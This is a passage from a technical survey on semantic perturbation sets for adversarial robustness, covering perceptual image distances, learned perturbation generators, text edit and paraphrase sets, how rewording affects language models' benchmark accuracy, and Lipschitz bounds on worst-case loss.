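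The network and the radius r are chosen by hand, and Laidlaw and colleagues ran a study to inform these choices. Online participants saw an original image and an altered one for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths each. With AlexNet activations, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS distance matched participants' answers better than L₂ distance did.

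This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by visibility, but weaker evidence about individual images, because the correlation is between averages. The participants also judged whether they could see a change, not whether it altered the meaning of the image. A person can easily see that a photograph of a dog has been rotated by 30 degrees or had a sticker added next to the dog, but the photograph still shows a dog. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately aim for changes that people cannot notice, so their set leaves out many changes that preserve meaning.

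The perceptual ball is harder to search than a norm ball because there is no simple way to project an image back into it. Their strongest attack maximizes the loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − r), and adjusts λ to find a damaging image within distance r of the original. With r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it reduced every network they tested to below 10% accuracy. The most robust network, which they had trained on damaging images from the perceptual ball, classified 71.6% of the original images correctly but only 9.8% under the attack.

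That training helped more against attacks the network had not seen. The network classified 27.8% of images correctly under each of four attacks: L∞, L₂, smooth displacement and recolouring. Training directly on all four achieved 21.4%, and training on a norm ball achieved at most 4.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that similarly visible changes have similar LPIPS distances but widely different L_p distances, so a moderate LPIPS radius covers several kinds of attack. However, the network was less accurate on the original images, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for training on all four attacks.

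They also tried using the network under training to compute the distance. This gave 82.4% accuracy on the original images and 21.9% under all four attacks. But then S(x) changes whenever the network's weights do, so two networks would have different sets. For evaluation they used a separate AlexNet, whose distances had matched the participants' judgements best.

### Attacks on the distance itself

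A perceptual distance computed by a neural network can have adversarial examples. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim, a newer distance that combines each image's embeddings from three large networks and takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two images' combined embeddings. On a dataset where people had judged which of two variants looked more like a reference image, DreamSim agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Agreement dropped to 46.3% after an adversary changed the reference image by an L₂ distance of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a distance of 2.0.

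In another test, 500 ImageNet pictures were each altered by a change of L₂ norm 1, chosen to move the picture as far as possible from its original in DreamSim's embedding. The altered pictures looked identical to the originals, but their average distance from them was about 0.6, a value otherwise found between pictures of different things. A DreamSim ball around x can therefore exclude images that look identical to x.

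LipSim replaces DreamSim's embedding with one that has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Write h(x) for the embedding, scaled to length 1, so that d(x, x′) = 1 − h(x) · h(x′). If an adversary adds v to x, then

|d(x + v, x′) − d(x, x′)| = |(h(x + v) − h(x)) · h(x′)| ≤ ‖h(x + v) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₂

The first inequality holds because h(x′) has length 1, and the second is the Lipschitz condition. The bound is tighter for the distance between an image and its own altered copy. For vectors of length 1, d is half the squared Euclidean distance, so d(x, x + v) is at most ‖v‖₂²/2. A change of size 1 therefore produces a distance of at most 0.5, and Ghazanfari and colleagues measured distances close to zero under attack.

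LipSim's embedding is a network of 1-Lipschitz layers that was trained to imitate DreamSim and then tuned on the human judgements. The guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where LipSim agrees with people 85.6% of the time, about ten points less than DreamSim. Under an attack of size 2.0, it still agrees 72.2% of the time. A version tuned for larger margins agrees 82.9% of the time without an attack. For 66.4% of the comparisons, the Lipschitz bound proves that this version keeps its correct answer under any change of L₂ size up to 36/255, or 0.14. At 108/255, the figure is 23.5%.

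The Lipschitz condition stops a tiny change in pixels from causing a large distance, but it doesn't stop two quite different pictures from having a small distance. An embedding that sent every image to the same vector would satisfy the condition and be useless. The only evidence that LipSim avoids this second error is its agreement with human judgements, which isn't guaranteed. The bound also implies that a LipSim ball of radius r contains the entire L₂ ball of radius √(2r), including any label changes inside it. At r = 0.5, that L₂ ball has radius 1, far smaller than the distance of 19 at which a goldfinch had become a pineapple.

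### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, use labelled examples instead of a perceptual network to measure how unsafe a change to an image is. They treat a change as unsafe if it moves the image towards another class. Safety therefore depends on both the image and the direction of the change, so moving by v can be unsafe when moving by −v is safe.

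For an image x, the method stores a selection of training images x̃ from other classes. The projected displacement of a change v is

d(x, v) = max over x̃ of max(0, v · (x̃ − x)) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂²)

The dot product measures how far v moves towards x̃, and movement away from x̃ counts as zero. Suppose the only stored image differs from x by (4, 0) and β = 1/2, so the denominator is 8. The change (1, 0) has a displacement of 4/8 = 0.5, and (2, 0) has a displacement of 1. The changes (−1, 0) and (0, 10) both have a displacement of 0, although (0, 10) is by far the largest of the four.

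The number of stored images and β must be chosen by hand. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 images per class, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes means comparing each image with 49,950 others. They set β to 1/2 as a rule of thumb. If β were 1, a displacement of 1 would take x to x̃, so the set would include images just short of x̃ that plainly show the other class.

With β = 1/2 and a limit of 1, the formula becomes v · (x̃ − x) ≤ ‖x̃ − x‖₂²/2, which holds exactly when x + v is at least as close to x as to x̃ in L₂ distance. S(x) is therefore the set of images that are no closer to any stored image of another class than to x. This set is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex and easy to project onto, unlike a perceptual ball. But the method still relies on pixel distance, which handles even one-pixel shifts badly.

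An exact version replaces the stored images with the true boundaries between classes and measures how far v goes towards each boundary, as a fraction of the distance to it. If x + v has a different label from x, then v has crossed a boundary and its displacement is greater than 1, so the exact set with a limit of 1 never contains a label change. But computing this set requires the correct label of every image, the same circularity that affects a perfectly aligned distance. The practical version does not guarantee that its set excludes label changes.

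Muthukumar and colleagues tested the practical version on 150 combinations of corruption and severity, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For unsafe changes, they replaced each picture with one from a different class. On average, a single limit could exclude the unsafe replacements while admitting most of the corruptions. DreamSim could do the same, but L∞ distance could not. This is a fairly easy test, since replacing a whole picture is much cruder than editing a digit until it becomes another digit. The corruptions did not include rotations or shifts, and the researchers assumed that the corruptions preserved labels, without asking people to check. Some severe fog and snow corruptions had high displacements, which may be right, because they can hide most of the picture.

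The measure can use information about the task. If a mask marks the part of the image that matters, the measure can exclude changes elsewhere. In one example, adding the mask reduced the displacement for a background change from 1.4 to 0 and increased the displacement for an object change from 0.68 to 1.78. The measure can also distinguish between confusing a foxhound with a fire engine and confusing it with a wolfhound.

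### Learned generators

Wong and Kolter learn the set from examples. They need pairs (x, x̃) in which x̃ is a perturbed version of x, such as two photographs of the same room under different lights, but no formula for the perturbation. A generator g takes x and a vector of numbers z, called a latent vector, and produces an image. The set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This looks like an explicit transformation with z in place of the angle and shift, except that training determines what z does. An attack searches over z in an ordinary L₂ ball, so existing attack, training and certification methods work with little change.

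Wong and Kolter propose two tests of such a set. The "necessary subset" property holds with error δ for a pair (x, x̃) if some member of S(x) is within δ of x̃. It ensures that the adversary can use something close to each real perturbation. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that x̃ have an average likelihood under the model, over random z from the ball, of at least some threshold, so that random members of the set make useful training data.

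Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder with three networks. The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over z. The prior network takes only x and outputs another normal distribution over z. The decoder g turns x and a z drawn from the encoder's distribution into an image. Training makes this image resemble x̃ and keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior's, as measured by KL divergence. After training, S(x) uses only the prior and the decoder, and ‖z‖ measures the distance from the prior's centre in standard deviations.

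Two theorems connect training to the two properties. Suppose training raises the average log-likelihood of x̃ to at least R and keeps the divergence in each latent dimension i below a limit set by Kᵢ. The first theorem proves that some z with

‖z‖ ≤ Bρ + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

produces an image whose squared error is at most

δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α)

Here m is the number of pixel values, ρ is the radius that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and B depends on the Kᵢ. As training approaches its theoretical optimum, δ goes to 0 and the radius goes to ρ.

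The proof starts from the average error over the encoder's distribution. Suppose this average is 0.01, and take a region that holds half of the probability. If the error were above 0.02 everywhere in that region, the region alone would push the average above 0.01. So at least one z in the region has an error of 0.02 or less. The rest of the proof bounds how far this z can be from the centre of the prior, given that the encoder's distribution is close to the prior.

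The second theorem bounds the average error over random z in the ball by δ times a factor that grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and the radius. The measured divergences range from 22 to 69, so this factor is probably enormous, and measured errors are better evidence than the theorem.

Neither theorem limits the worst member of the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a triangular peak of height a and width 2/a². Its average is at most 1/a, so a function with a peak of height 100 can have an average of 0.01. Since worst-case loss is a maximum, an adversary needs only one such peak. Wong and Kolter accept this risk because they think a set that is too large is generally better for adversarial testing than one that is too small. That is reasonable for a defender who wants to overlook nothing, but the defender can then mistake changes in an image's true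 label for model errors.

Errors were measured as mean squared differences from x̃ in three settings. The MNIST digits were rotated, rescaled and moved, so the true perturbation set was known. The CIFAR-10 pairs used twelve severe corruptions, including blur, snow and compression. The lighting data contained about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions.

| Setting | Closest member found | Average random member | Farthest member found |
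| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformed MNIST | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. The closest member is therefore similar to the real corrupted image but not identical. The farthest member can be distant even in a good set, because a digit rotated to the left should be far from the same digit rotated to the right. On MNIST, a generator trained on one perturbed copy of each digit matched the closest-member error of a generator trained on unlimited copies.

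The radius of the CIFAR-10 set partly reflects the type of corruption. A radius of 5 includes all of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow. Wong and Kolter set the full radius to 28, the largest distance from the prior's centre at which the encoder placed any validation pair. They tested classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which cover 25%, 50% and 75% of the pairs.

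| Training data | Original images | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images only | 95.2% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random members of S(x) | 94.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Damaging members of S(x) | 94.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on random members of the learned set gave higher accuracy than training on the real corrupted images it was learned from, both on the original images and under attack. Training on damaging members found by search added about three more points at the two smaller radii and twelve at the largest. The comparison favours the learned set somewhat, since the same generator supplies both the training images and the attacks. But training on the damaging members also raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.9% on three real corruptions absent from the generator's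 training data.

For lighting, the task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Against attacks at the full radius of 17, training on real lighting changes gave 27.1% accuracy, and training on damaging members of the perturbation set gave 35.4%. Under ordinary lighting changes, training on real changes did better, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7%. Wong and Kolter noticed that attacks at the full radius had begun to cast dark shadows over parts of the scene. A shadow doesn't change the material, but if nobody can see the material, an error there no longer shows much about the model.

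A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, can replace the autoencoder as the generator of variations of x. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a 2023 method, AdvDiffuser, that uses one to synthesize adversarial images. Wong and Kolter's theorems would not carry over automatically, because their proofs depend on the autoencoder's normal distributions. More realistic images could also still fail to keep the label of x, since a realistic picture can show the wrong animal. The most direct check is to have people label the images that an attack finds. Labeling random samples is not enough, because they will usually miss a narrow peak in the loss that a search for the maximum can reach.

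## How semantic perturbation sets are specified for text

A colour value in an 8-bit image can change by one step, 1/255 of the range, without anyone noticing. Text has no comparable step, and changing a single letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "this film is now a favourite" becomes "this film is not a favourite". Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that text also has no standard distance measure like the L_p norm, and that measuring how similar two sentences are in meaning is itself a research field.

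Researchers define perturbation sets for text by limiting the number of edits, listing replacements for each word, setting a radius in an embedding space, or having a language model or people approve each paraphrase. The short positive review "this film is now a favourite" can illustrate all four methods.

### Edits within a Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The perturbation set is

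S(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k}

The review has 28 characters. With k = 1 and an alphabet of 26 letters plus the space, S(x) contains 1,512 strings: the original, 28 deletions, 728 replacements and 755 different insertions. With k = 2, it contains about a million.

Most of these strings are typos like "this flm is now a favourite", which people read without trouble. But even with k = 1, the set contains "this film is not a favourite" and "this firm is now a favourite". It leaves out "this movie is now a favourite", which is five edits away.

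Extra rules can remove some of the bad strings. Some attacks leave the first and last letters of each word unchanged, which excludes "not" but allows "firm". *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts a rule that excludes both by forbidding edits that create an English word absent from the original.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the rule on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions to vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. The researchers trained the caption network to keep the vector of an edited caption close to the vector that the original network gave the unedited caption. To find a damaging edit, their attack tries a space character at up to 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space does the most harm,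 and then tries up to 50 random characters there.

The starting model classified 74.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Training against unrestricted one-character edits lowered this to 65.5%, although the pictures and the image network were unchanged. Training with the rule against new words had little effect on ImageNet accuracy and still made the caption network more robust. It raised accuracy at naming the topic of a news text from 44.5% to 63.3% when an adversary could change one character.

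The loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a task with no adversary, probably occurred because the unrestricted set of edits was too large. "A photo of a cat" is one edit from "a photo of a car", so training against unrestricted edits pulls the two vectors together, even though CLIP needs them apart to distinguish cats from cars.

The news test did not use the rule, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable responses to a text whose meaning has changed. The rule also checks only spelling, so with k = 2 it allows "this film is nto a favourite". This contains no new English word, but most people will read "nto" as "not".

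### Independent word substitutions

A substitution set gives each position i in the text a list S(x, i) of permitted words, including the original word. The adversary chooses one word from each list:

S(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i}

Suppose the lists allow "film", "movie" or "picture" at one position in a sentence, "now" or "currently" at another, and "favourite", "favorite" or "preferred" at a third, with no alternatives for the other words. The set contains 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 sentences. Real reviews are longer, so their sets are much larger. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the largest set for an IMDB film review has 10^271 variants, and the median review has 10^31, about as many as 103 words with two options each would produce.

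That paper builds its lists from "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to keep antonyms like "good" and "bad" apart. The candidates for each word are its eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit. A language model then filters out any replacement that lowers the log-likelihood of the text by more than a threshold, which should remove unnatural phrases like "this film is now a preferred". The classifier under attack uses different word vectors, so the counter-fitted ones are used only to define S(x).

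Because the lists of permitted word swaps are fixed in advance, anyone can check whether a text belongs to the set, and researchers can train a classifier with a proven bound on its loss over the whole set. A single permitted swap can change a model's prediction. One normally trained classifier labelled a review negative when it began "I've finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

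Treating all neighbouring words as the same word fails as a defence because closeness is not transitive. Linking each word to its neighbours, their neighbours and so on puts 19,122 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 into one group, which includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the other words, 79% have no neighbours, so the adversary has many options for some words and none for others.

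However good the lists are, the set still leaves out paraphrases with a different structure, such as "I have come to love this movie".

### Do substitutions keep the meaning?

Michel and colleagues argue that an attack on a machine translation system should preserve the meaning of the source text and damage the meaning of the translation. Without the condition on the source, an attacker could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and count the correct translation of the new sentence as a failure.

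One method scores an attack on a translation model by adding two numbers. The first is the similarity between the original and altered source text, from 0 to 1, and the second is the fraction by which the translation's similarity to a reference translation falls. If the source similarity is 0.8 and the translation's similarity to the reference drops from 50 to 30, the total is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged the source.

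Their attacks replaced words in French, German and Czech sentences that four models translated into English, which makes twelve combinations of language and model. One attack could use any replacement word. Another could use only a word's ten nearest neighbours in the translation model's own embedding, and another only scrambled the letters inside words. Adding up the published scores gives the following totals:

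| Permitted replacement | Range of totals | Combinations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any word | 0.93 to 1.01 | 1 of 12 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0 of 12 |
| Scrambled letters | 1.03 to 1.10 | 12 of 12 |

Near neighbours did not reliably have the same meaning. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the neighbour attack replaced "pourquoi" with "interrogez", which means "interrogate". The comparison favours scrambling, though, because the similarity score, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters. A scrambled word therefore keeps many of the points that a perfect synonym with different letters would lose. Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it agreed with human ratings better than two more common scores.

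Asking people is more direct. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and kept the texts that fooled the classifier. They then recruited 378 people. Each person read five altered and five unaltered texts, never two versions of the same one, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Each person also compared four altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

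| Attack | Gave the original's label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
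| All altered texts | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Participants disagreed with the original label for 28% of the altered texts, but they also disagreed with it for 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence, and "good" and "bad" usually fit the same gap. For the top four attacks, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. These include FGA, the genetic attack from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, which is some evidence that substitutions from that paper's lists preserve the label.

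An altered text can keep its label even if its meaning changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported that people gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and that altered reviews scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results roughly support the claim about labels, but their participants rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning at 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost".

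*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that crowdworkers tended to disagree that replacement words preserved the meaning. This held for every attack tested, whether workers saw the two words alone or in context. Such findings depend heavily on how strict the test is. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes counting a change as meaning-preserving only if judges rate it at least 4 out of 5 on average, where 4 means "agree".

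An attack that usually preserves the label can still clearly change it in some cases. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts for which five workers each labelled a sample of 5,581, includes a case where IGA replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Limiting the number of replacements would not have prevented this. A count of changed words is a poor measure of semantic distance, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the share of words changed and whether people kept the original label.

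All these rates come from successful attacks, which probably change the true label more often than random members of S(x) do. If a swap reverses a review's meaning, a good classifier will change its prediction, and the attack will count as a success. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the set as a whole, but they are more relevant to worst-case loss, because the maximum over S(x) selects the same kind of text.

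### Paraphrases within a radius of a proxy embedding

A sentence encoder maps a whole sentence to one vector, so it can compare sentences with different lengths and word orders. If e is an encoder separate from the classifier, its vectors are a proxy embedding, and the perturbation set is

S(x) = {x′ : x′ is a sentence and ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖₂ ≤ η}

Papers usually state the limit as a minimum cosine similarity instead of a radius η. If both vectors have length 1, one determines the other. For unit vectors u and v,

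‖u − v‖₂² = ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² − 2u · v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so η² = 2 − 2cos. A minimum cosine of 0.95 gives η² = 0.1 and a radius of about 0.32.

| Minimum cosine | Radius η | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 8° |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 26° |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 37° |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 60° |

Even at a cosine of 0.95, the radius is almost a third of the vectors' length. The conversion fails when the vectors differ in length. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are 2 apart.

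Suppose an encoder gives the cosines below for the film review (the values are invented) and the radius is 0.32.

| Sentence | Cosine | Distance | In S(x)? | Same label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| this movie has become a favourite | 0.96 | 0.28 | Yes | Yes |
| this film is not a favourite | 0.97 | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| I could watch it every week | 0.70 | 0.77 | No | Yes |

No radius sorts these three correctly, because the sentence with the wrong label is the closest. It shares five of its six words with the original, and an encoder that responds strongly to shared words will place it nearby. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly object to studies that check their attacks with cosine similarity alone, because it is a poor substitute for human judgement.

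### The embedding gap

A proof about a classifier usually covers a region of vector space, but the people who rely on it care about sentences. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap. Their example is a chatbot that must by law admit that it is a machine. Its developer wants a guarantee that it recognizes when users ask whether it is one, however they phrase the question.

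To get a verified region, a verifier takes a region, such as a ball, around the vector of a known question and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier succeeds. High verifiability can be of little use because, as with balls around word embeddings, most vectors in a region belong to no real text. The region may therefore contain no question other than the one at its centre. Casadio and colleagues call such a region poorly generalisable. They measure generalisability by using programs to reword sentences and checking whether the new sentences fall in the verified regions.

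A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase a user's question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence's vector lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. Such a sentence falsifies the region, and falsifiability measures whether searches find such sentences.

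Smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer real rewordings. Casadio and colleagues instead embed a sentence together with several rewordings and enclose the resulting vectors in a box. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would fit better, but computing it takes too long in a space with many dimensions.

They also rotate the box to fit the points. For example, if three rewordings have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the smallest upright box is a square with area 4, and two of its corners contain no rewordings. A box rotated by 45 degrees can shrink to the line segment that connects the three points.

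In experiments, boxes built from rewordings were easier to verify and more generalisable than balls, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. But each box also includes every vector between the rewordings, so someone has to search it for sentences with the wrong meaning. Reporting verifiability without generalisability and the results of that search would hide whether the proof covers the questions people ask.

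### Paraphrases that a model or a person approves

The remaining approach generates candidate paraphrases and keeps those that pass a judge. If G(x) is the list of candidates,

S(x) = {x} ∪ {x′ in G(x) : the judge accepts x′ as equivalent to x}

This set is finite and usually small, so a tester can compute the worst-case loss exactly by trying every member. It can include "I have come to love this movie", but it leaves out any text the generator didn't produce.

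In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions with a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "be polite". A program discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked the same thing, and a separate model checked that each implied the other. A pair should fail if the implication holds in only one direction. For example, "This film is now my only favourite" implies "this film is now a favourite", but the reverse is false.

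Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But worst-case loss requires every member of the set to be valid. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, agreement was 92.4% and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases. If 7.6% of paraphrases are invalid and the errors are independent, roughly half of the questions have at least one invalid paraphrase. Requiring GPT-5's approval as well raised agreement to about 97.7%, which by the same calculation reduces the share to about one in six.

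Using different models to write and judge the rewrites keeps a model from approving its own mistakes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite each of 285 prompts once. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then judged each rewrite without seeing each other's verdict. They checked the meaning, the task's constraints, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. The robustness comparison used 262 prompts. Because each prompt had only one rewrite, the comparison can show whether results depend on the wording on average, but it provides little information about the worst case.

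### How rewording changes language models' accuracy

A benchmark normally tests one wording of each question, so the reported error rate is an ordinary loss. The share of questions that a model answers correctly in every approved wording is 1 minus the worst-case 0-1 loss.

Faghih and colleagues measured both for 13 models, using each model's most likely answer so that random sampling could not cause differences. Average accuracy across paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and always within 7.3 points. Individual answers were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings, a difference of 0.9 points. But it answered only 25.0% correctly in every wording, a robustness gap of 13.3 points. It answered 49.2% correctly in at least one wording,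 so correct answers gained in some wordings largely offset those lost in others when averaged.

The gap on GSM8K is less clear because the paper gives two values, 70.0% and 87.2%, for the share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly, so the gap is either 24 or about 7 percentage points.

Some of the instability came from bad paraphrases. On 3.1% of GSM8K questions, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across wordings. Making the filter stricter by adding GPT-5 reduced this rate by about a third, to 2.0%, but the rate for the weaker GPT-3.5 stayed at about 12.7%.

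Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report far larger gaps. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, small compared with the leading models of 2026, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Each problem had about 20 variants. Some changed only spacing or politeness, while others addressed the reader as a farmer or an artist, or broke the problem into several questions. On GSM8K, the model Phi-4 answered 93.4% of problems correctly in the original wording, but it answered only 38.2% correctly in every wording, a gap of 55 points. It answered 99.2% correctly in at least one wording.

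The effect depended heavily on the kind of change to the text. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. When all variants were tested, 67.2% of problems had answers that changed between right and wrong at least once. Testing one variant per problem detected only 30% of these problems, while testing five detected 74% and testing ten detected 93%.

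These variants probably do not all preserve the meaning. In one example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, and the rewritten version asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the rewrite dropped the number. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to reject such variants but did not compare its decisions with people's. When they replaced both this model and the one that marked the answers, the average gap fell from 45.9 to 36.2 points, but the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. The ranking is therefore better supported than the size of the gap.

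In multiple-choice tests, an adversary can also reword the answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced only the correct option with whichever paraphrase the model scored highest. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. Rewording only the wrong options reduced accuracy by 12% to 13%. Accuracy changed even though the questions stayed the same, so the definition of S(x) for such a test must specify which parts of the text the adversary may reword.

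## Why a Lipschitz constant limits the increase in loss

An attack that searches S(x) gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but little information about inputs it never tried. A Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound because it limits how fast the model's scores can change as the input moves. If the adversary can move the input only a limited distance, the loss can rise only by a limited amount.

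### The additive bound

Take an input x with label y, and let x′ be any member of S(x). The bound needs three assumptions:

- The loss is L-Lipschitz in the scores, so |ℓ(s, y) − ℓ(s′, y)| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖ for any two score vectors s and s′.
- The scores are K-Lipschitz in the semantic distance, so ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · d(x, x′).
- The set lies within radius r, so d(x, x′) ≤ r for every x′ in S(x).

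Applying them in order gives

ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ L · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ LK · d(x, x′) ≤ LKr

This holds for every x′ in S(x), so it holds for the most damaging one. Averaging over inputs then gives

worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + LKr

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski et al., 2017) derived this bound for norm balls. The argument doesn't require d to come from a norm, or even to satisfy the triangle inequality, so it also holds for a semantic distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) mentions a text classifier whose layers have known Lipschitz constants in a version of the Levenshtein distance, so its guarantee holds up to a certain number of edits.

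### What fails without each assumption

The 0-1 loss violates the first assumption. It jumps from 0 to 1 when another class's score exceeds the correct class's, however little the scores have moved, so no L exists. Cross-entropy satisfies the assumption if the scores are logits. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 for the correct class. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to at most 2, so Cisse and colleagues use L = 2 when they measure score changes by the largest entry. For Euclidean length, they use L = √2. But cross-entropy is not Lipschitz in the probabilities. For example, if the correct class's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69.

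The second assumption is the easiest to get wrong, because K must use the same distance as r. The half-black, half-white image moves an L₂ distance of 9.8 when it shifts by one pixel. A network with a constant of 1 in pixel distance may change its scores by 9.8 under that shift, enough to raise cross-entropy by 13.9. If the semantic distance of the shift is 0.1, multiplying the pixel constant by this radius and by √2 gives 0.14, which is not a valid bound on the increase in loss from the shift.

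A small K is also not an advantage if the distance reflects meaning poorly. In the invented example from the previous section, an encoder placed "this film is not a favourite" at a distance of 0.24 from "this film is now a favourite". A good sentiment classifier has to label these sentences differently. If its logit gap goes from 3 to −3, its K with respect to that distance is at least 25, and a classifier with a much smaller K would probably get one of the two sentences wrong.

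The third assumption must hold for every member of S(x), because the adversary can choose the farthest one. If even one word list contains a bad synonym, r has to be large enough to cover it. The bound also covers any inputs within distance r that are outside S(x), so it may be looser than necessary for S(x) alone.

The inequality holds even if S(x) contains inputs whose correct label differs from that of x, but a low worst-case loss is then undesirable, as it was for the certified MNIST model.

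### A worked example

Suppose a model has an average cross-entropy of 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the correct class. A gap is the correct class's logit minus a rival's logit. Suppose that each gap changes by at most K = 10 per unit of semantic distance, and that the adversary can move an input by a semantic distance of at most r = 0.1. Each gap can then shrink by at most 1.

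In terms of the gaps, cross-entropy is

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−gap))

where the sum runs over the rival classes. Shrinking every gap by 1 multiplies each exponential by e. The quantity inside the logarithm therefore grows by a factor of at most e, and the loss rises by at most 1. So L = 1 when K refers to gaps, and

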